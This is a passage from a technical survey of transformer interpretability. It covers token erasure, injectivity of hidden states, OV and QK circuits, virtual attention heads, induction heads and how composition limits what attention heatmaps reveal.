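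Erasure means that a linear probe can no longer identify the token. The model may still be able to recover the word's pieces from its representation of "northeastern". But labeling that position "astern" on a heatmap would mislead readers even if no information from outside the word had reached it.

### Deleting information from the stream

A probe could fail to recover a position's token because the model has removed the token's embedding or because other vectors have swamped it. Removal requires a component that reads a vector and writes its negative, while swamping requires no special mechanism. If later layers add vectors whose sum is ten times as long as the embedding, normalisation will shrink the embedding's part to roughly a tenth before the next layer reads it.

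Two patterns in the weights led Elhage and colleagues to suspect that some components delete information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they subtract the direction they detect. Some heads attend mostly to their own position and have large negative eigenvalues in $W_O W_V$. Such a head has directions $v$ with $W_O W_V v = -\lambda v$. If it attends only to its own position and $\lambda = 1$, it adds $-v$ to a stream that contains $v$, which cancels $v$. Elhage and colleagues noted that such components may delete information only under certain conditions.

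Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, caught heads doing this in a four-layer model. They tracked the output $b$ of one first-layer head through the stream with the ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

where $a$ is the stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if $b$ is still fully there and 0 if the stream has no component left in its direction. It stayed close to 1 through the first two layers and then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 percent of the output.

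To check the cause, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the value inputs of the six heads. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were removing the vector in response to receiving it as input. This is good evidence that deletion happens, but only for one head in one small model. The deleted vector was also a head's output, not a token embedding. Part of its effect barely changed when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so it may have carried little information about particular tokens.

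*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) provides evidence on more recent models from their weights alone. It compares the input and output weights of MLP neurons in twelve models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. In all twelve, the typical neuron in the early-middle layers writes in a direction somewhat similar to one that it reads, which strengthens or elaborates what is already there. The balance shifts towards subtraction only in the last layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11 write clearly along a direction that they read, and most of these add to it. An earlier analysis of GPT-2 found the subtracting neurons mainly in early layers, so GPT-2 may be a poor guide to newer models on this point.

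This fits poorly with a simple account of token erasure as deletion. Llama-2-7b is one of the twelve models, and its tokens become unreadable in the early layers, where subtracting neurons seem to be scarce. A few such neurons could be enough, or attention heads could remove the token, but it is at least as plausible that the new representation of the word swamps it. Gerstner and Schütze had not yet disabled any of the neurons to check the functions inferred from their weights.

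### Injectivity

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a text-generating transformer, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same hidden state at their last position. A map from prompts to states with no such collisions is called injective. If the map is injective, the last hidden state determines the entire prompt, including the last position's own token. This seems to contradict any claim that information about the token is lost.

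The proof takes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and treats the squared distance between their final states, $\lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$, as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$. With the usual smooth components, this function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. A single choice of parameters that gives the prompts different final states rules out the first case. If they differ in the last token, one can set the layers' outputs to zero so that only the embedding remains. If they differ earlier, one can set a head to attend almost entirely to the first place where they differ. Random initial parameters therefore give the two prompts different final states with probability one. Training preserves this property because gradient descent can't map a region of parameters with volume into a set without any.

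The theorem allows collisions built by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The state (1,1) from the red-car example is one such collision. Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models, making about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two final-position states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The threshold for a collision was one millionth.

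But two hidden states can differ by too little for a later head to read the difference easily. If the first head in the red-car example writes at 99.9 percent strength into the dimensions that hold the position's own token, "red car" leaves (0.999, 1) and "car red" leaves (1, 0.999). The distance between them is about 0.0014, well above the threshold, so the map is injective. But a later head would have to magnify this difference a thousandfold to make it as large as the difference between the two words.

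SIPIT, the recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built, has resources that no head has. It works through the text from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position. For each candidate, it runs the model on the text recovered so far plus that candidate and checks whether the result matches the recorded hidden state. This requires the model's weights and the states at all positions. SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds per 20-token prompt, and every token of 50 shorter prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. A head multiplies the state once by a fixed matrix, which in the typical models above responds to only 64 directions.

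Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, show that recovery can take a lot of computation. They started from GPT-2's last-layer states and adjusted an artificial input vector by gradient descent until the model reproduced the recorded state. They then looked for the nearest real tokens and tested them in the model. With up to 1,000 steps per token and 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token prompts exactly. This rose to 97.5 percent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, at 27.5 seconds per token. The failures were mostly common function words, which have many close neighbours among the embeddings. SIPIT recovered all of the prompts in a direct comparison, so the failures came from the search method, not from information missing in the states.

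Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is never the reason a probe fails. If the theorem's conditions hold, they are right, including about token erasure. But the failed probe is more relevant to the mixing objection than the theorem is, because a head also reads linearly, and through a narrower matrix than the probe's. If a good linear probe can't identify a token, a head will probably have trouble copying it.

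### Whether later layers use the token

In small attention-only models, a position's own token still directly affects the output. In the final step, a matrix turns the whole sum, including the token's embedding, into scores for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding's direct contribution, which doesn't require any attention head to read the token, often helps predict common pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

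Huang and Hahn provide an indirect test in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave it texts with a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then had it complete the same sentence. The model answered from the text ("Literature") about 60 percent of the time and otherwise from what it had learned in training ("Physics"). They then replaced the values in one group of 256 of the 1,536 dimensions with those from a run where a made-up name replaced Planck's throughout. With this change, the model always answered from the text. Using values from a run where only the first mention of the name was changed did not affect the share of "Physics" answers.

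These dimensions apparently hold knowledge about the name at or near the current position, and the model uses them at layer 11. Huang and Hahn found that a different group holds knowledge that attention has brought in from elsewhere. They changed the dimensions at every position at once and did not know the detailed circuit, so the test doesn't show which position mattered. The test also concerns a whole name, not a single token. This fits with token erasure, since a position may keep "Max Planck" in these layers rather than the last piece of "Planck".

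## What does a head read when it attends to a position?

A position usually holds more information than one head can read. Huang and Hahn tried to interpret all of GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 4, which their method splits into eleven groups of dimensions. Five groups, totaling 512 of the 768 dimensions, hold the last few tokens in slightly different ways. One group of 64 holds the previous token, and another of 64 mostly records whether the current token is a repeat. Position and topic have 32 dimensions each, and Huang and Hahn could not explain the last two groups of 32. A head in this model has only 64 dimensions, so it cannot read most of this information.

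### Examining the weights

The most direct way to find out what a head takes is to check which directions $W_V$ reads and which directions $W_O$ writes. To test for one kind of content, a researcher first needs the directions that hold it, for example one of Huang and Hahn's groups. Let the columns of $B$ be $k$ perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. The share of the head's reading that falls on them is

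$$\text{share}(B) = \frac{\lVert W_O W_V B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W_O W_V\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. For directions picked at random in a stream of width $d$, the average share is $k/d$. For the previous-token group that would be 64/768, or about 8 percent. A head with a much larger share is well placed to copy the previous token, and a head with a share near zero can't copy it from there at all. The product $W_O W_V B$ also gives the directions in which the content arrives, which one can then compare with the directions that later heads read.

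For a particular text, the calculation can go further. If $x_j^{(s)}$ is the part of the hidden state at position $j$ that lies in group $s$, then, with the normalisation held fixed,

$$A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\, x_j = \sum_s A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\, x_j^{(s)} .$$

Each term is the part of the head's output that comes from one kind of content. Huang and Hahn propose examining heads this way but have not yet done it.

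A head can attend to a position because of one thing stored there and move another, so the keys need to be checked separately from the values. The red-car example shows this if its text is extended to "red car red". Each position still stores its own token in the first two dimensions and the previous token in the last two, so the three positions hold (1,0,0,0), (0,1,1,0) and (1,0,0,1). At the last position, a second-layer head forms its query from the position's own token, (1,0). It forms its keys from the previous-token dimensions, which gives (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), so only the key at "car" matches. Its values come from the own-token dimensions, so it copies "car", the word that followed "red" last time.

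Heads that do this, which researchers call induction heads, are common in trained models. The attention pattern alone correctly identifies the token that moved, but only the QK circuit shows that the head attended there because of the "red" stored at that position.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a less clear-cut example in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. Their training procedure favours splits in which only a few pieces matter on any given input, and tests this by switching off the others in the most damaging combinations it can find. One query piece responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matches two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there". When either key piece matters, the same four value pieces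 are the most likely to matter too, and the values seem to carry both grammatical information and content. The keys here therefore depend largely on which word is at the position, while the values carry broader information.

### Do different heads use separate channels?

In the second layer of the same model, nearly every head attends to the previous token to some extent, largely because of one pair of query and key pieces. Both pieces matter on more than 96 percent of tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent positions dropped sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Someone labeling these heads from a heatmap would give several of them the same label.

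Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether heads that attend to the previous position also move the same content. They measured how much the heads' reading directions overlap, and did the same for their writing directions, giving more weight to directions along which the stream varies in real text. Compared with random matrices, the reading subspaces overlapped about as much or slightly less, and the writing subspaces about as much or slightly more. Bushnaq and colleagues call these effects "very weak" and suggest that by reading different parts of the previous position, several heads can carry more than one head could.

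The low overlap between the subspaces these heads read is hard to interpret as learned separation, because random subspaces of a wide stream also overlap little. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream overlap by about 8 percent on average, measured by the squared cosines of their principal angles. We would therefore expect roughly this result even if training had done nothing to keep the heads apart. It is still evidence that the heads are not copies of one another. Here the attention pattern correctly identifies the position the heads read from, but we need their OV circuits to see that they read different information from it.

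Huang and Hahn have stronger evidence that later layers use a channel, although it doesn't identify which heads use it. In their replacement test for the previous token in GPT-2 Small, changing the previous-token group shifted the gap between two candidate names' scores by 3.60, while the next largest effect of any group was 0.03.

GPT-2's position vectors already give every hidden state information about its place in the text. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) found five heads in the second and third layers that write this information again in new directions. For a given token, a smooth function of position explains 90 to 99 percent of the variation in what each of these heads writes. Almost all the variation in the original position vectors lies along ten directions, but at most 19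 percent of the variation in any of these heads' positional output lies along the same ten. The positional output is also about as large as the original vectors, or larger.

They then removed the 20 dimensions that hold most of the new record from the five heads' outputs, leaving the original position vectors in place. The model's loss rose by 0.0117 nats per token, equivalent to a fall of about 1.2 percent in the probability of the correct next token. The loss rose most, by 0.028 nats, for tokens inside numbers. Removing the same dimensions from second-layer heads that don't write position there raised the loss by only 0.0003 nats, and removing 20 random dimensions raised it by 0.0011.

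This is good evidence that later layers read position from the new directions, since the old record was still available to them. The controls are fairly lenient, because both presumably remove much less of what the heads write than the main test does. The channels also aren't fully separate. Two of the heads overlap by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and another two by only 0.02, where chance is 0.004.

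### Working back from a head's output

Examining weights is of limited use when nobody knows which directions hold what. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, start from a head's output vector $z$ and look for all the inputs that would have produced nearly the same vector:

$$\{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold, usually 0.1. The information in the vector is whatever these inputs have in common. If they all have John as their subject and differ in every other way, the vector contains only the information that the subject is John.

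There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so Huang and colleagues train a second transformer to generate candidates from the vector. They run each candidate through the original model to check its distance from that vector. This keeps out inputs that don't belong, but the generator could still miss some that do. For a model that adds three-digit numbers, they checked all 810,000 possible inputs against eight output vectors and found no such omissions. Earlier researchers had used purpose-built tests to work out the roles of 26 GPT-2 heads in a task with names. Huang and colleagues applied their method to the same heads and reached a different conclusion about only three. The choice of threshold mainly affects how detailed the reading is. With a looser threshold, "5 and 7 are the hundreds digits" might become "one of the hundreds digits is 5".

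One of their cases directly shows what a head takes from a position. They trained a small model, with two layers of one head each, on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8", where the last digit is the number of times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar. In the first layer, the "v" after the bar attends to the earlier copies of "v". The hidden state at the "v" after the bar then holds both the letter and its count, and the MLP makes the count more distinct. In the second layer, the colon attends almost entirely to that "v". The inputs that match this head's output have the same count but often a different letter, so the head passes on the count and largely drops the letter.

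The attention pattern alone would be misleading here, because it shows a link to "v" but the head takes a fact about the whole string. The OV circuit should show that the head reads the count. Huang and colleagues suspect that the head's value matrix reads a subspace for the count, but they didn't check the weights. They did confirm the count's route by replacing the first-layer output at the "v" with one from a string that differed in one letter and had a different count. The model's preference switched to the new count, and also replacing the second-layer head's output had almost no further effect.

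Some heads in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, take different facts from the same subject. The inputs that matched one head's output shared the words "York" or "University", and included the University of York in England. The inputs that matched another head's output all had to do with Canada, and included York University, which is in Toronto, but not the University of York. A heatmap linking both heads to the name could not show which head takes the surface text and which takes the country, but the heads' OV circuits could if we knew which directions hold each fact.

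### Commas, labels and other summary positions

The letter "v" in the counting model is a summary position, where later layers read information that the model has gathered from other tokens. Summary positions are the examples that best support the mixing objection, and they also occur in models trained on ordinary text.

Tigges and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models store sentiment at punctuation marks and names as well as at emotional words. When they removed the sentiment direction from the hidden states of a model classifying film reviews, the model lost 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from removing it at commas alone. A heatmap would have pointed to a comma, which expresses no sentiment. The OV circuit of a head attending there could show that the head reads the sentiment direction, but not which words the sentiment came from, because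 that depends on what earlier heads wrote at the comma.

Label words raise a similar question. A prompt might contain several reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with a review for the model to label. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed that shallow layers gather each example's content at its label and deeper layers read it from there. Adler and colleagues point to a 2025 circuit analysis of Gemma-2-2B in which, similarly, early layers write context into the positions of the examples and later layers combine it into a representation of the task. If a head attends to "positive", the attention pattern alone doesn't show whether the head reads the label, a summary of the review, or both. One could use the OV circuit to separate these if the model stores them in different directions.

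Huang and Hahn found something comparable in the group of Qwen2.5-1.5B's dimensions that holds knowledge brought in by attention. In texts about Nobel laureates, this group seems to hold the field of the most recently recognised person, even at tokens such as "Prize", "Nobel" and the full stop. At a first name like "Kenneth", which isn't enough to identify anyone, the group still holds the previous laureate's field. They suggest that once the model has recognised a name, attention heads copy that person's field to many later positions. They base this explanation on inspecting examples and say it needs more rigorous tests. If they are right, a later head that reads this group at "Kenneth" would take a fact about somebody else. Someone looking at the attention pattern would link the fact to the wrong person, and the OV circuit would show only that the head had taken a field of work, not whose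 it was.

Adler and colleagues describe a head in GPT-2's tenth layer that seems to move the topic of a document. They calculated what the head would write on average for the tokens present, subtracted this from its actual output, and translated the remainder into vocabulary words. In each of the eight largest departures from this average in 600,000 tokens of web text, the words fitted a topic. In a list of references, for example, the head put about half of its attention on "er", the end of the surname "Meer", and the remainder translated to "Bengal", "Delhi" and "India". The token "er" does not itself suggest India, so the information probably came from a summary stored there or at another attended position.

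In three of the eight cases, the head attended most to the marker that opens the text. That position can't hold the topic, because the causal mask prevents it from receiving anything from later tokens, so the topic must have come from positions with smaller weights. Ranking positions by attention weight alone would have put the wrong one first, but multiplying each position's hidden state by the OV circuit would have shown that the marker contributes the same vector in every text. We can't tell from eight extreme cases how often the head does this.

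A head that attends to punctuation may be reading the mark itself rather than a summary stored there. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, one key piece responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". In most heads of the second layer, it draws attention to earlier commas, full stops and line breaks. The OV pieces that overlap with it most are also associated with punctuation and similar tokens, so the heads may be recording which mark came last, which would help the model close a bracket or continue a bulleted list. In that case, the label on the heatmap would correctly describe what the heads read. An attention weight on a comma therefore fits either explanation until one examines the OV circuit.

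### Information carried by the attention weights

Attention weights can carry information of their own, apart from what is in the values. Three of the five position heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the start marker, a common place for heads to put attention when they have little to move. The marker's value is the same vector, $v_0$, whichever position attends to it. At position $p$ the output is

$$o_p = a(p)\,v_0 + \text{contributions from other positions},$$

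where $a(p)$ is the weight on the marker. Although $v_0$ contains nothing about $p$, the weight changes smoothly with $p$. The position vectors explain between 91 and 99.6 percent of its variation in the three heads. The amount of $v_0$ in the output therefore encodes how far into the text the current position is. This accounts for 23 to 41 percent of the variation in what the heads write for a given token, and shifts in their attention to nearby tokens also contribute.

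Adler and colleagues' main text describes these heads as moving the position of the start marker, but the measurements in their appendix fit the explanation above better. The attention pattern for one position, even together with the OV circuit, would suggest that the heads move a constant. To see that the heads encode position, one has to compare the attention weights across positions and use the QK circuit to explain why those weights change.

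Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in their addition model, which has two layers of four heads. On one input, a first-layer head at the equals sign attended almost entirely to one of the two tens digits, an 8, yet its output contained more than the 8. In all the inputs that InversionView matched to that output, the other tens digit was at least 4, so the output also encoded that the tens would carry into the hundreds.

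To check this, they wrote inputs with the same 8 and a smaller second digit. The head's output moved far from the original, and its attention pattern also changed. The head attends almost only to the 8 when the other digit is large enough, so an output made up of the 8 alone is a sign that the other digit is not small. This can't be seen from the original pattern, even combined with the OV circuit, because both describe what the head took from the 8. Seeing it requires knowing how the head attends when the other digit is different, which depends on the QK circuit. The head is in the first layer, before any mixing, so the heatmap label correctly names the attended token, but it leaves out a digit that affected the output.

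## When does an attention pattern identify the token that mattered?

Elhage and colleagues offered their framework as a partial answer to critics of using attention patterns as explanations. For models with attention heads but no MLPs, they write out every route by which a token can reach the output. An attention pattern is easy to read when the head works directly from token embeddings. It can mislead when the head uses what an earlier head wrote, and how it misleads depends on whether the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries, keys or values. They call these cases Q-, K- and V-composition.

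### Path expansion

Take a model with two layers and one head in each, and set normalisation aside. Each layer keeps the existing stream and adds its head's output, so it multiplies the stream by $\mathrm{Id} + A\otimes W$, where $W$ is short for the head's $W_O W_V$. Multiplying out the two layers gives

$$(\mathrm{Id} + A_2\otimes W_2)(\mathrm{Id} + A_1\otimes W_1) = \mathrm{Id} + A_1\otimes W_1 + A_2\otimes W_2 + A_2A_1\otimes W_2W_1 .$$

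The left side has one factor for each layer, and the right side has one term for each route through the model. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting "path expansion." With twelve heads per layer instead of one, the right side would have 169 terms: one that skips the heads, 24 that pass through a single head, and 144 that pass through two.

The term $\mathrm{Id}$ is the direct route, by which a token's own embedding reaches the output without passing through either head.

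The first-order terms, $A_1\otimes W_1$ and $A_2\otimes W_2$, each pass through one head. In both, a weight on a position is a weight on the token at that position. This holds for the first head's term because the first head reads only embeddings. It also holds for the second head's term, which contains only what the second head takes from the original embeddings, which are still in the stream as part of the sum. Whatever the second head takes from the first head's output is in the last term. As far as values are concerned, the expansion therefore confines the mixing objection to one of the four terms.

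First-order terms also show how a head affects the prediction. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind". The effect of attending to "keep" doesn't depend on where the head attends from, so if the same head also attends from "at" to "keep" and raises "bay", it must raise both "mind" and "bay" after either phrase, "keep … in" or "keep … at". They often observed such side effects, which make the model's predictions worse, but the pattern still correctly identifies "keep" as the source.

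### Virtual attention heads

The last term, $A_2A_1\otimes W_2W_1$, is V-composition. It has the same form as an ordinary head, with $A_2A_1$ as its attention pattern and $W_2W_1$ as its output-value matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head.

Suppose the text has three positions with embeddings $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The first head always attends one position back, and the second head attends from position 3 to position 2. The product $A_2A_1$ then sends position 3 to position 1, and the final state at position 3 is

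$$x_3 + W_1x_2 + W_2x_2 + W_2W_1x_1 .$$

The second head's pattern shows a weight of 1 on position 2, but the head outputs $W_2x_2 + W_2W_1x_1$. This can contain the tokens at both positions 1 and 2, in amounts set by $W_2W_1$ and $W_2$ respectively. In the red-car example, one choice of value matrix made the second term zero and the other made the first term zero, so the same pattern could move either "car" or "red".

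Real patterns spread their weight over several positions, and the product can then look quite different from either pattern. Let

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0\\ 0 & 0.7 & 0.3\end{bmatrix},$$

and let the second head's weights at position 3 be (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Multiplying this row by $A_1$ gives (0.66, 0.31, 0.03). The second head's heatmap shows almost nothing on position 1, but in the virtual head position 1 has about two thirds of the weight. (Attention rollout multiplies patterns in much this way, but without $W_2W_1$.)

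Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads might do useful work that ordinary heads do not. They often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, perhaps because two previous-token heads in a row already have that effect. An ordinary head can also be too large for a small task, such as passing on whether the text is in the past tense. Virtual heads are also plentiful, since GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in different layers and 380,160 chains of three.

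### Composition through queries and keys

V-composition changes what a head moves. Q- and K-composition change where it attends. To see how, suppose the first head puts all its weight on one position, so that position $i$ receives $W_1x_{i'}$ and position $j$ receives $W_1x_{j'}$. With $M = W_Q^{\top}W_K$ for the second head, its score from $i$ to $j$ before softmax is

$$x_i^{\top}Mx_j + x_i^{\top}MW_1x_{j'} + (W_1x_{i'})^{\top}Mx_j + (W_1x_{i'})^{\top}MW_1x_{j'} .$$

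The first term compares the tokens at $i$ and $j$ themselves. The second is K-composition, where the first head has changed the second head's key at $j$. The third is Q-composition, where the first head has changed the second head's query at $i$, and the fourth involves both changes. The tokens at $i'$ and $j'$ can therefore raise or lower the weight on $j$ even if the second head's output contains nothing from them.

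We can't summarise this with another product of patterns. Softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of all the other positions, so a small change in one token can move the weight elsewhere. The product can also give the relevant token zero weight. Suppose that at position 3 the first head attends to position 2, and the information it copies from there makes the second head attend only to position 1. Row 3 of $A_2A_1$ is then row 1 of $A_1$, and the causal mask puts all of that row's weight on position 1. Position 2 gets no weight, although it determined where the second head attended.

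GPT-2 Small completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". In the circuit that earlier researchers found for this task, "mover" heads attend from the last position to "Alice" and copy the name. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes how inhibition heads in earlier layers write to the last position, which changes the movers' queries so that they avoid "Bob". A mover's heatmap correctly shows that the name was copied from "Alice", but it doesn't show that the head attended there because "Bob" was repeated.

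The inhibition heads in turn depend on V-composition. They attend to the second "Bob", where an earlier head has written that the name is a duplicate. *Talking Heads* gives the example of head 3.0, which writes this information, and head 7.9, which reads it through its values (the numbers are layer and head, counting from zero). A heatmap that links head 7.9 to the second "Bob" therefore leaves out the first "Bob", even though the name is a duplicate only because it appeared there first.

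### Induction heads

Elhage and colleagues use induction heads as their main illustration because their attention pattern is both informative and misleading. In a text like "A B … A", an induction head attends from the second A to B and raises the score of B as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language could not produce it.

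As in the "red car red" example, a previous-token head copies A to B, and the induction head's key at B reads that copy. This match is the K-composition term in the score above. The induction head then moves the value $W_2x_B$, a first-order term.

The pattern therefore correctly shows that information moved from B, but it doesn't show the role of the earlier A. If we replace that A with an unrelated token, the match disappears. In Elhage and colleagues' models, the induction head then attends to the first token of the text and does nothing, so it no longer helps the model predict B. The earlier A determines this outcome even though it has no weight in the pattern. Someone who looked only at the previous-token head's heatmap would also misjudge that head, since the heatmap shows only attention to the preceding position.

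Gradients may not help here either, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. When an induction head attends to B with near certainty, a small change to B's key barely affects the weight, so a gradient method assigns little credit to the earlier A.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) later traced the same arrangement in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split the stream at each position into "features", which are directions that a separately trained network picks out and that researchers can often label. They then wrote each attention score as a sum of interactions between pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. For the prompt "I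 always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model answers "Sally". Some heads copy "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", and later heads attend to "Sally" partly because a feature there marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing that feature from the keys of selected heads, roughly 3 to 10 percent of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good causal evidence of K-composition in a large model, though it comes from only one prompt. They suspect they needed so many heads because other heads attend in place of the ones they disturb. When they froze the other heads' patterns, they needed fewer than half as many.

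The match doesn't have to be between identical tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in the same model that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query side carries a feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line, and the key side carries a feature for a line break after that sound. The head then copies the line break, just as a literal induction head would. A heatmap would correctly show that the head copied from the line break, but not that it matched on the rhyme.

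Luger and colleagues also give a case where the attended token looks accidental. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attends from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia at the "a" position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, which fits their finding that the head tends to link places that don't belong together. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far below 0.87, so the Zambian features explain only part of the original weight.

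### Freezing patterns and removing terms

We can gauge how much the misleading terms matter by measuring V-composition separately. Elhage and colleagues did this by turning their thought experiment with fixed attention patterns into an actual test. When the patterns are frozen, changing one head's output can't alter where another head attends, so it can affect other heads only through their values.

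They used this to remove terms from the expansion according to how many heads each one passes through.

1. Run the model normally and save all the patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output but add zero to the stream in its place. Every head now reads bare embeddings, and the loss (the prediction error) is that of the direct route alone.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in step 2. The loss now reflects the direct route and the first-order terms. Meanwhile each head reads a stream that contains those outputs, so its new output includes the second-order terms. Save it.
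4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. In a two-layer model this restores the full computation.

The difference in loss between two successive runs is the marginal effect of one order of terms. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, virtual heads had a fairly small marginal effect. Most of the reduction in loss came from single heads, especially those in the second layer. The researchers concluded that anyone trying to understand such a model should not give priority to virtual heads.

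The test is not evidence against Q- and K-composition, because the saved patterns came from a normal run and so already include any influence the first layer had on where the second layer attends. For example, the induction heads in this model can't work without K-composition, but their contribution still counts as first-order in the test.

Elhage and colleagues also measured composition from the weights and first reported that only K-composition was significant, and only with one first-layer head. They later found a bug in the software that produced the diagram of these results. To save time, the software reordered a product of matrices, which preserves the trace and eigenvalues but changes the norm they wanted. The resulting number measured how much a head's query draws on the subspace an earlier head has moved data into. Induction heads should score highly on this measure, so the diagram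 highlighted induction and filtered out other composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this diagram, so it doesn't change the result about virtual heads.

The finding that V-composition is minor may not carry over to other small models. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a model with two layers and one head per layer on a six-token version of the Alice-and-Bob task. He then subtracted the first head's output from one input of the second head at a time. Accuracy dropped by about 100 percent for the queries, 93 percent for the values and 27 percent for the keys. The paper's abstract attributes the composition mainly to queries and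 keys, but the drops were largest for queries and values. The exact balance means little because the model had a stream of only eight dimensions and saw only 60 different sequences, but the result does show that V-composition can be minor in one two-layer model and essential in another. Composition wasn't necessary for the task, since a single layer with two heads solved it perfectly.

Researchers still use frozen patterns. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) calls freezing them while removing a head "pattern-preserving ablation" and reports similar results when later patterns could change. For the heads in that study, changes in where later heads attended apparently accounted for little of the effect. Attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a given prompt, also freeze the patterns. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this made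 their group's earlier graphs useless for many prompts. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph traced the output "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model had attended there.

### How much composition do large models use?

Elhage and colleagues guessed that virtual heads would matter more in larger models. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, checked the weights of every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using the score that the software bug had garbled. For V-composition it is

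$$C = \frac{\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F}{\lVert W_2\rVert_F\,\lVert W_1\rVert_F},$$

which is zero if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes. If the two heads' directions were random relative to each other, $C^2$ would average $1/d$ in a stream of width $d$. The scores for K- and Q-composition replace the later head's $W_2$ with its query-key matrix or the transpose of that matrix. The table gives the share of head pairs at least two standard deviations above or below chance, in the smallest GPT-2 and in the largest model that Wang examined.

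| | GPT-2 Small: above / below | Pythia-6.9B: above / below |
|---|---|---|
| K-composition | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Q-composition | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| V-composition | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

In all seven models, more pairs fell below chance than above it for V-composition. Training seems to turn most heads' value inputs away from what earlier heads write, though Wang doesn't explain why. This is mildly encouraging for reading heatmaps, since V-composition lets a head carry information from tokens other than the one it attends to. But a quarter of GPT-2 Small's pairs is still nearly 2,400 potential virtual heads. The score also covers everything a pair could pass on, so it could be low even if the pair passes on one important fact. And because it is computed from the weights alone, it doesn't show whether the earlier head writes useful information at the positions where the later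 one attends.

Wang did test one part of the map by intervention. He grouped GPT-2 Small's heads by their strongest connections, and one group of 30 contained all five of the model's induction heads. He then gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much easier the copy was to predict. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7 percent of that advantage, against a median of 1.9 percent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent. Much of the copying therefore depends on heads other than those whose attention patterns point to the copied token. The same previous-token head had the highest K-composition score with each of the five induction heads, as expected from the two-head mechanism.

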